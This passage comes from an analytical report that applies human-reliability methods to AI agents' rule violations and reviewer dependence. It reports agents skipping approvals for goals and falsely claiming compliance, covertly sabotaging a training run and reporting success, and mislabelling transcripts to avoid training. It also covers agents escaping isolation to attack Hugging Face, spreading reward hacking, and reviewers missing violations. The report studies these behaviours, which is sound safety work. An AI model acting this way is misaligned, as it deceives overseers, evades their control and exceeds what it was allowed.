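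About 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step. Roughly 17% had claimed by the end, so the average hazard over the other 19 steps was only about 0.7%. The models differed, and the researchers describe three patterns:

- a nearly flat hazard, as in GPT-4o-mini
- an early spike, as in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite
- an early spike followed by a second rise between minutes 14 and 19, in Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small.

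The third pattern resembles a bathtub curve, with risk higher at the start and end of a run than in the middle. The groups are not sharply defined, since Qwen3-235B appears with the flat models in one part of the paper and with the early-spike models in another.

The early spike depended on the instructions. Many agents were told to play a child, an old person or someone who craved marshmallows, and the odds of claiming at a given step were almost nine times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed these roles, the spike shrank and nearly all agents waited until the end. The pooled curve therefore falls at least partly because it mixes agents with very different instructions, as with the mixture of easy and hard tasks.

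The late rise is harder to explain. About a fifth of the agents that gave in late mentioned fatigue or boredom, compared with about a tenth of all agents that gave in. The researchers suspect that the models were repeating what people say about waiting. The prompt also included the number of minutes that had passed, so the agent may have responded to the clock rather than to the growing context.

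### How much of the bathtub appears

None of these studies shows a complete bathtub curve for rule violations. The curve's early decline appears in the first few steps of the waiting task and is due in large part to the roles. Differences between tasks could produce METR's falling curves, so they do not support this early decline.

The late rise in risk has better support, but only over short runs and for particular causes. In arithmetic, task errors become more frequent within 48 to 96 steps. Two models increasingly ignored a formatting rule over 25 turns, while Gemma 4 31B hardly ever ignored it. The evidence on safety rules covers up to 160 turns, and repeating the rule in those runs almost eliminated the increase. "Wear-out" is therefore a misleading name for this effect, because wear in a machine part is lasting damage.

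A flat middle is the hardest part to confirm, because a study too small to detect a change will also produce a curve that looks flat. If an agent averages one violation in 1,000 steps and its hazard is twice as high in the second half of a run as in the first, a developer would need about 170 runs of 500 steps to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At one violation in 100,000 steps, the developer would need about 14,000 runs. The developer should also have the agent attempt each task several times, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks could hide a rise.

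## Are an agent's violations errors in the sense these methods assume?

Hazard curves and degrees of dependence describe failures that happen at some rate, such as a pump breaking down or an operator misreading a gauge. An agent that deletes a production table may have made a similar error by mistaking it for a test copy. But it may also have understood the rule and decided that finishing the migration mattered more. Methods built for unintended failures might estimate deliberate violations poorly.

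### What the THERP handbook counts as an error

THERP covers more deliberate rule-breaking than this objection suggests. Swain and Guttmann define an error as an action outside the limits a system can tolerate, without attaching blame. They include intentional errors, in which an operator does something wrong that he believes is right, or better than the prescribed method. In one example, an operator vents slightly radioactive gas because he won't wait for the automatic systems. In another, staff loosen equipment settings because managers have harshly penalized people for shutting the reactor down unnecessarily. The handbook also gives estimated probabilities for staff not using written procedures.

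Swain and Guttmann exclude only malevolent behavior, meaning deliberate acts "calculated to produce a harmful effect". An agent that skips an approval to pay a supplier on time is therefore within THERP's scope. It is less clear whether THERP covers an agent that secretly sabotages a project it considers unethical, since the agent may mean well.

### Slips, mistakes and deliberate violations

The psychologist James Reason classified unsafe acts by intention. In a slip or lapse, a person's action does not go as planned, such as when they forget a step. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason describes violations as usually deliberate but non-malevolent departures from safety rules. He puts sabotage in a separate category. An agent can also break a rule through a slip or a mistake, so violations in Reason's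 sense need the longer name "deliberate violations".

Reason's example of British railway shunters shows how a job can force people to break a rule. The rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing the wagons together. But some couplings were too short to connect except at the moment of contact, when the buffers were compressed, so the only immediate way to do the job was to stand between the moving wagons. Reason adds that workers who have broken a rule out of necessity often find the new way easier and make it a habit.

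Later HRA methods pay more attention to such situations. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes a gradual improvement in accounting for the conditions that lead people to act unsafely. ATHEANA, a method published by NRC (2000), has analysts search for unsafe acts and the "error-forcing context" behind them. This suits the shunters, because an analyst could find the cause of their violations by studying the work. However, a report funded by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) noted that earlier work had classified or quantified accidental errors but gave managers little practical advice on deliberate violations.

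### Why a chosen violation has a less stable probability

The probability of a slip depends mainly on the task and the working conditions, while that of a deliberate violation also depends on what the person or agent expects to gain and whether they expect anyone to notice.

In an illustrative model, an agent repeatedly has the chance to skip an approval. The penalty for getting caught is 1 unit, and the benefit of skipping varies at random between 0 and 1. The agent skips the approval whenever the benefit exceeds its estimated chance of getting caught. It estimates that chance as (times caught + 1)/(violations + 2), which is a half before its first violation.

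| Agent's record so far | Estimated chance of getting caught | Chance of a violation at the next opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | 1/2 | 50% |
| One violation, unnoticed | 1/3 | 67% |
| Two violations, both unnoticed | 1/4 | 75% |
| One violation, caught | 2/3 | 33% |

Yang and Park's formula gives a degree of dependence of (0.67 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.33 after one unnoticed violation, which is between THERP's moderate and high levels. After a violation that somebody catches, the formula gives −0.33, but THERP leaves out negative dependence. If half of first violations go unnoticed, the two effects cancel out, and an analyst who pooled the logs would find no dependence at the next opportunity. The effect of a violation also persists through any number of steps in which the agent obeys the rule, because the agent learns nothing about detection from obeying.

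Even for people, it is uncertain how much the expectation of being caught affects rule-breaking. Reason reports a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform, in which a model based on supervision and punishment explained 20% of the variation in rule-breaking. Four other factors, including the opportunity to work in a different way and confidence in one's own skill, explained 64%. Adding supervision and punishment raised this only to 67%. However, one of the four factors was the operators' own estimate of how likely they were to behave in a certain way, such as breaking a rule. That estimate is so close to the behavior it predicts that the 64% is weaker evidence for the four factors than it seems.

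Reason also thinks that the crews involved in the Chernobyl explosion and the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* had probably broken rules before without harm. The experiments with forced histories did not test whether breaking rules without consequences affects agents in the same way.

### Rules outweighed by a goal

*Unfinished-Bench* provides the most detailed evidence on why agents break rules they have read. The researchers tested 12 open models on office tasks in 97 scenarios, with 13,968 runs in total. As in the shunters' case, an agent could fully complete the task only by breaking a rule. (The researchers compare this with the impossible tasks that contributed to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.) The user stated the rule in some versions, and in others the agent had to find it in an internal document. In the runs "with persistence", the software pressed the agent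 to finish, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The position of the rule mattered more than the pressure to finish. Agents had rarely missed the rule. In 98.3% of the document violations with persistence, it had appeared on their screen before they first used a work tool.

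A language model then classified 178 violations from tasks on which the same agent had obeyed the rule without persistence. In 66 of them (37%), the agent ran a command as a test or by mistake, misidentified the protected item, or included it in a bulk command. Most of these look like slips or mistakes. In the other 112, the agent acted more deliberately. In 52 of those, it used an emergency option to get past a block.

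Agents cited the user's goal in 83% of the 178 violations. They mentioned that the approver was away in 20%, and assumed that the tool would block a wrong action in 20%, though these two groups may overlap. Judging by what the agents wrote, goals seem to have mattered more than the chance of getting caught. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes similar results from another benchmark, in which agents recognized that they were violating constraints and went ahead. A rating scale in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) has a level for agents that justify a violation by the high stakes of the goal.

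The agent's final report falsely claimed compliance in 60 of the 178 cases. A false claim does not always show an intention to deceive, because an agent that has convinced itself that an exception applied may believe it followed the rules. But in one run, the model Muse Glimmer 30B falsely recorded that a finance chief had approved a regulatory return by email, and then submitted the return.

### Covert action

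*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, published by Anthropic) describes clearer cases of concealment. The study placed agents in simulated workplaces and ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, the agent works for an AI company that plans to remove a model's capacity for introspection during training. The agent has objected on welfare grounds, and the project lead has overruled it.

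Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of these it hid what it had done. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. It had found that the program loaded a stored file without checking the contents, so it replaced the file with zeros. The training then ran normally but removed nothing, and Gemini reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one run. Several of these models often interfered but told the team, as GPT-5.5 did in 7 of 20 runs.

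Concealment distorts the count of violations as well as their causes. An analyst who relied on Gemini's own disclosures would have estimated a rate of 40% (8 of 20) instead of 95%. A threatened penalty can make this worse. In a separate cybersecurity scenario, Gemini deleted files after learning that it could lose its access for making unauthorized changes. A correction might therefore lower the recorded rate of violations without lowering the true one.

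Blocking an agent's action can also lead it to try a different one. In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company was publishing a misleading safety result. It accepted an order to drop the matter, but later tried to email outside auditors. When the software blocked the email, the model helped a hesitant employee word a post for researchers at other companies.

The same model can also fail in different ways on the same task. Lynch and colleagues had agents work for a founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. GPT-5.5 altered company records to hide evidence in 13 of 20 runs. In one run of the scenario, it read accounts that showed the payment but never mentioned a problem, which looks like a mistake. In another, it identified the fraud and, after the founder told it to stop, warned investors from his laptop. Pointing out the suspicious payment might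 prevent the oversight but provoke the warning to investors, so a developer could not work out what to change from a single failure rate.

### Are stable frequencies enough?

A defender of the error model can reply that motives do not matter. If an agent breaks a rule in 30% of runs under certain conditions, an analyst can use that figure without knowing why. EPRI's method already includes incorrect goals as a failure mode, although Thornsbury and colleagues use the term for cases where operators have misjudged the situation, which Reason would call a mistake.

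*Unfinished-Bench* gives the reply some support. Six models broke document rules in at least half of their runs without persistence. Every scenario had two variants with different names, amounts and wording, and each of these models' violation rates differed by no more than about 7 percentage points between the two. Largely deliberate violations can therefore have a stable frequency while the rule, the goal and the tools stay the same. But when these conditions change, the rate can change greatly. The violation rate for gpt-oss-120b was 13% when the user stated the rule, 65% when the rule was in a document, and 90% when the agent was also under pressure to finish.

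Lynch and colleagues varied only the stated consequence of labeling a transcript. They gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. When told that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train models against such behavior, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When told this about "compliant" transcripts instead, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. With no stated consequence, the rate was 18.9%.

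Part of this rate came from ambiguity in the question, since some models treated an ethical refusal as obedience to a higher rule. Under a stricter definition of compliance, Claude Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, and it mostly declined to answer instead. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models were likely to defend, so the lower rates for other companies' models do not show that those models are more reliable in general.

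The design suggests a practical way to test whether any violation is a slip or a choice. A developer can keep the task the same and change the consequences of breaking the rule. The rate of slips should stay about the same, while the rate of chosen violations should change. The developer does not have to decide whether the agent really has intentions.

An analyst could treat the stated consequence as one more performance shaping factor and measure the rate under each version. This works if a developer can reproduce the relevant conditions in tests. The hardest condition to reproduce is the agent's belief that it is not in a test. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail in a simulated scenario rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated.

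If a developer sees no violations in 1,000 test runs, the usual 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 0.3% per run. If the agent's rate is 7% when it believes that nobody is testing it, that estimate is too low by a factor of at least 23. More test runs would lower the limit further without making it more accurate. There is no standard correction, because the effect differs between cases. Gemini covertly sabotaged the training in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. That difference is too small to show an effect.

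### Which violations the error model can cover

The table is a new application of Reason's categories to agents. It treats covert action as a separate category because covert action can make tests misleading whether or not the agent means harm.

| Kind of violation | What an analyst can estimate | When the estimate applies |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse, such as forgetting a rule | Rate per opportunity | In similar tasks with a similar amount of context |
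| Mistake, such as misreading a rule | Chance of the misunderstanding, which all the affected steps share | With the same instructions and files |
| Open violation for the sake of a goal | Rate for each combination of goal, pressure, rule position and available bypass | Only for the combinations tested |
| Covert violation | Whether the agent ever does it in tests | Gives no reliable rate for actual use |

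Sorting violations into these rows is uncertain because it relies partly on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused its action. When in doubt, an analyst can use the test of changed consequences.

For covert violations, the analyst can stop estimating the probability of an attempt and assume that the agent will try to delete production data by the route least likely to attract attention. A random error would seldom hit an unguarded gap like the unchecked file in the training program, but an agent can look for one. The analyst then has to determine whether the safeguards would stop the attempt. If the agent's credentials do not allow it to delete anything in the production database, and it cannot obtain others, the deletion fails whether it is a slip or sabotage.

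## Dependence between several agents, and between an agent and its checker

One safeguard in the database migration is a second model that reviews the agent's commands, much as one person in a plant checks another's work. THERP also covers such pairs, and its equations suit them better than they suit a long series of steps.

### A worker and a checker

Swain and Guttmann's handbook for the NRC discusses one person doing a task and another checking it. Ideally, an analyst would measure how often the checker misses the worker's errors. Usually there are data only on the worker, so the analyst may assume that the checker is about as accurate and then adjust for dependence. If both have an error probability of p and are independent, the probability that the worker makes an error and the checker misses it is p². Swain and Guttmann call such independence "most unusual", and they consider complete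 dependence between two people unusual too, though less so.

In the tax-return example, checking a sum by a different method weakens dependence but does not help with an ambiguous instruction. In another version, a customer takes his records to a tax preparation firm. If he lists an expense that is wrong but believable, the firm cannot detect the error, so dependence is complete. If he also prepares his own return separately, his arithmetic errors and the firm's are independent.

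A reviewing model is in the same position as the firm if it reads only an agent's summary of its work, but not if it queries the database itself. If the reviewer and the agent are copies of one model and read the same ambiguous rule, they may both misread it.

The table applies THERP's equations to the database migration, which is a new use of them. The agent issues a forbidden command in 1 of every 1,000 steps, and the reviewer's basic probability of missing one is 1 in 100. Steps are independent of one another.

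| Dependence between agent and reviewer | Reviewer misses the agent's violation | Violation gets through, per step | At least one gets through in 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% |
| Low | 6% | 1 in 17,000 | 2.4% |
| High | 50.5% | 1 in 2,000 | 18% |

Without a reviewer, the chance of at least one violation in 400 steps is 33%. High dependence therefore removes most of the reviewer's benefit.

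The reviewer's basic probability of missing a violation has to come from violations unrelated to how the agent tends to err, such as ones a tester has planted. If a developer tests the reviewer on violations the agent committed, the miss rate is already the conditional probability, so the developer doesn't need to choose a level of dependence.

A basic miss rate of 1 in 100 may also be optimistic. In *TeamBench* (2026), agents acting as verifiers accepted failed work 49.4% of the time when they gave a verdict. If a reviewer's basic miss rate is 50%, high dependence raises it only to 75%, so the developer should probably improve the reviewer before worrying about dependence. Some verifiers in *TeamBench* also edited the code they were supposed to judge, and no other agent checked those edits.

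### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The 60% figure does not measure how often one model is wrong when another is, which is what matters for a reviewer. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies.

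Identical wrong answers matter when models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured whether models fail on the same questions. On questions that most of the 15 models answered correctly, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. If two models have the same error rate, this correlation equals THERP's a, so these averages are close to its value for high dependence (0.5). The conversion is approximate because the models differed in accuracy. Some questions are hard for every model,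 which would explain why choosing a model from another family lowers the correlation so little.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each answer. Every model accepted its own errors more readily than those of other models, even after the study adjusted for the difficulty of the question and the leniency of the judge.

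Other evidence suggests weaker dependence between leading models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as verifiers overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If this overlap is the number of errors two verifiers share divided by the number that either makes, and the two err equally often, then when one errs, the other also errs 28% of the time on research tasks and 34% on coding tasks. So a is at most 0.28 on research tasks and 0.34 on coding tasks. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and the other two too lenient.

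How often pairs of models fail together does not determine how often a larger group does. If each of three safeguards fails 1 time in 100 and each pair fails together 1 time in 200, the chance that all three fail together could be anything from zero to 1 in 200. Chen found that all 67 models in a pool failed on 5.2% of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. However, that 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems.

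### What a different model adds

Engineers have long hoped that if several teams wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI agents to repeat a 1986 test of this idea. They ran 48 programs, all written to the same specification, on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Programs by different agents and in different languages made this mistake. An ambiguity in the specification caused some of the other failures.

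Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program accounted for 56% of the single-program failures, so much of the gain may have come from outvoting it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and 27% when one model had written all three. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Programs were more likely to fail together on unusual inputs, such as values at the limit of what a problem allowed. Giving a second copy of a model a different prompt therefore probably doesn't make it an independent reviewer.

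The evidence on reviewers themselves is more limited. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Planted errors also leave out mistakes that the writer and the reviewer make for the same reason, which a different model might help most to catch.

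### When one agent sees another's violation

Models can make the same mistakes without communicating, but agents that read one another's work can also pass on violations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code to fit the test and required agents to report a task they could not complete.

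When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Vaid also planted records with different numbers of accepted cheats, so that exposure did not depend on what a team had already done. The last column uses Yang and Park's formula, with p set to the rate for records with no accepted cheats.

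| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 0.49 |

These values range from high to nearly complete dependence. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A shared condition also affected the results. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without an example to copy.

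A further experiment used networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous code of six neighbors without any labels. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Taking 2% as p gives

a = (0.44 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02) = 0.43,

slightly below THERP's high level.

This figure may reflect conditions that neighbors shared as well as their influence on each other. None of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated, so the choice of problem mattered a great deal. Honest agents in some networks posted warnings, which cut cheating after three rounds from 30% to 12%. If the comparison pools different problems, or networks with and without warnings, cheaters will tend to have cheating neighbors even if no agent copies another. The figure also combines agents with one cheating neighbor and agents with several. The planted records show that agents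 influence each other, but not how much of the 0.43 this influence explains.

Cheating spread among agents even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. A reviewer that blocks a forbidden command but leaves it in a shared log may therefore encourage another violation.

Handing the work to a fresh agent helped more. Among agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

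In all these experiments, cheating was the only way to pass every test, so the results provide little evidence about how violations spread when agents can complete their work within the rules.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them.

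Some of the dependence was direct. One agent posted login details it had found and later a working method of attack. After another agent reproduced the method, hundreds abandoned other projects to use it. A single coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active.

The agents also had much in common from the start. Many had received impossible tasks because of an unintended flaw in the test. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

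Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. We cannot convert this figure into a degree of dependence because there is no comparable group that never saw the board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

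An analyst who multiplied 700 small probabilities would have called such an attack impossible. The agents all shared a safeguard, their isolation, and once some of them had defeated it, others could use the same route. EPRI's approach of treating actions with a shared cause as one event, here the loss of isolation, suits this case better.

The incident also shows why a checker needs its own source of information. Agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although METR saw only small tests of this. A reviewer who relied on those records would be like the tax firm with a false list of expenses.

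### A minimum for joint probabilities

An analyst can allow for known causes of dependence and still get an implausibly low joint probability. Swain and Guttmann treat such a result as a reason to reconsider the level of dependence. For two tasks with error probabilities of 0.003 each, independence gives a joint probability of 9 in a million, which they reject as too low for most human actions. Assuming low dependence raises it to about 150 in a million.

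Later guidance set an explicit minimum for the combined probability of all human failures in one accident sequence. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) traces this minimum to an NRC guide to good practice, which suggests that the probability should not be below about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower value. The guide sets a minimum because risk models leave out some shared causes of failure, such as an operator's heart attack. Presley and colleagues think the figure may have been meant as a prompt to look again at the estimate, but many analysts have treated it as an absolute limit.

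A minimum used that way can distort the results. If two combinations of failures each receive the minimum of 1 in 100,000, the model adds them to get 2 in 100,000. But one heart attack could cause both, so the correct total might be 1 in 100,000. The minimum can also make an accident that operators have five chances to prevent look as likely as one they have two chances to prevent. It also doesn't help a plant's managers see what to improve.

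EPRI's event for unknown causes avoids the double counting if the same event makes both combinations fail, because the model then counts it only once. Analysts still have to set the event's probability by judgment.

If an analyst assumes that the migration's three safeguards are independent, applying the NRC guide's minimum would raise the estimate tenfold. Assuming even low dependence gives an estimate above the minimum, so the minimum would then have no effect.

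The figure of 1 in 100,000 also isn't based on data about agents. A developer can instead look for events that would defeat every safeguard at once, such as giving an agent an administrator account that can bypass the permission check, switch off the reviewer and delete the backup. If that happens in 1 run in 10,000, the analyst should not put the chance of losing all three safeguards in a run below 1 in 10,000, however reliable each one is on its own. To show by testing alone that joint failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a joint failure.
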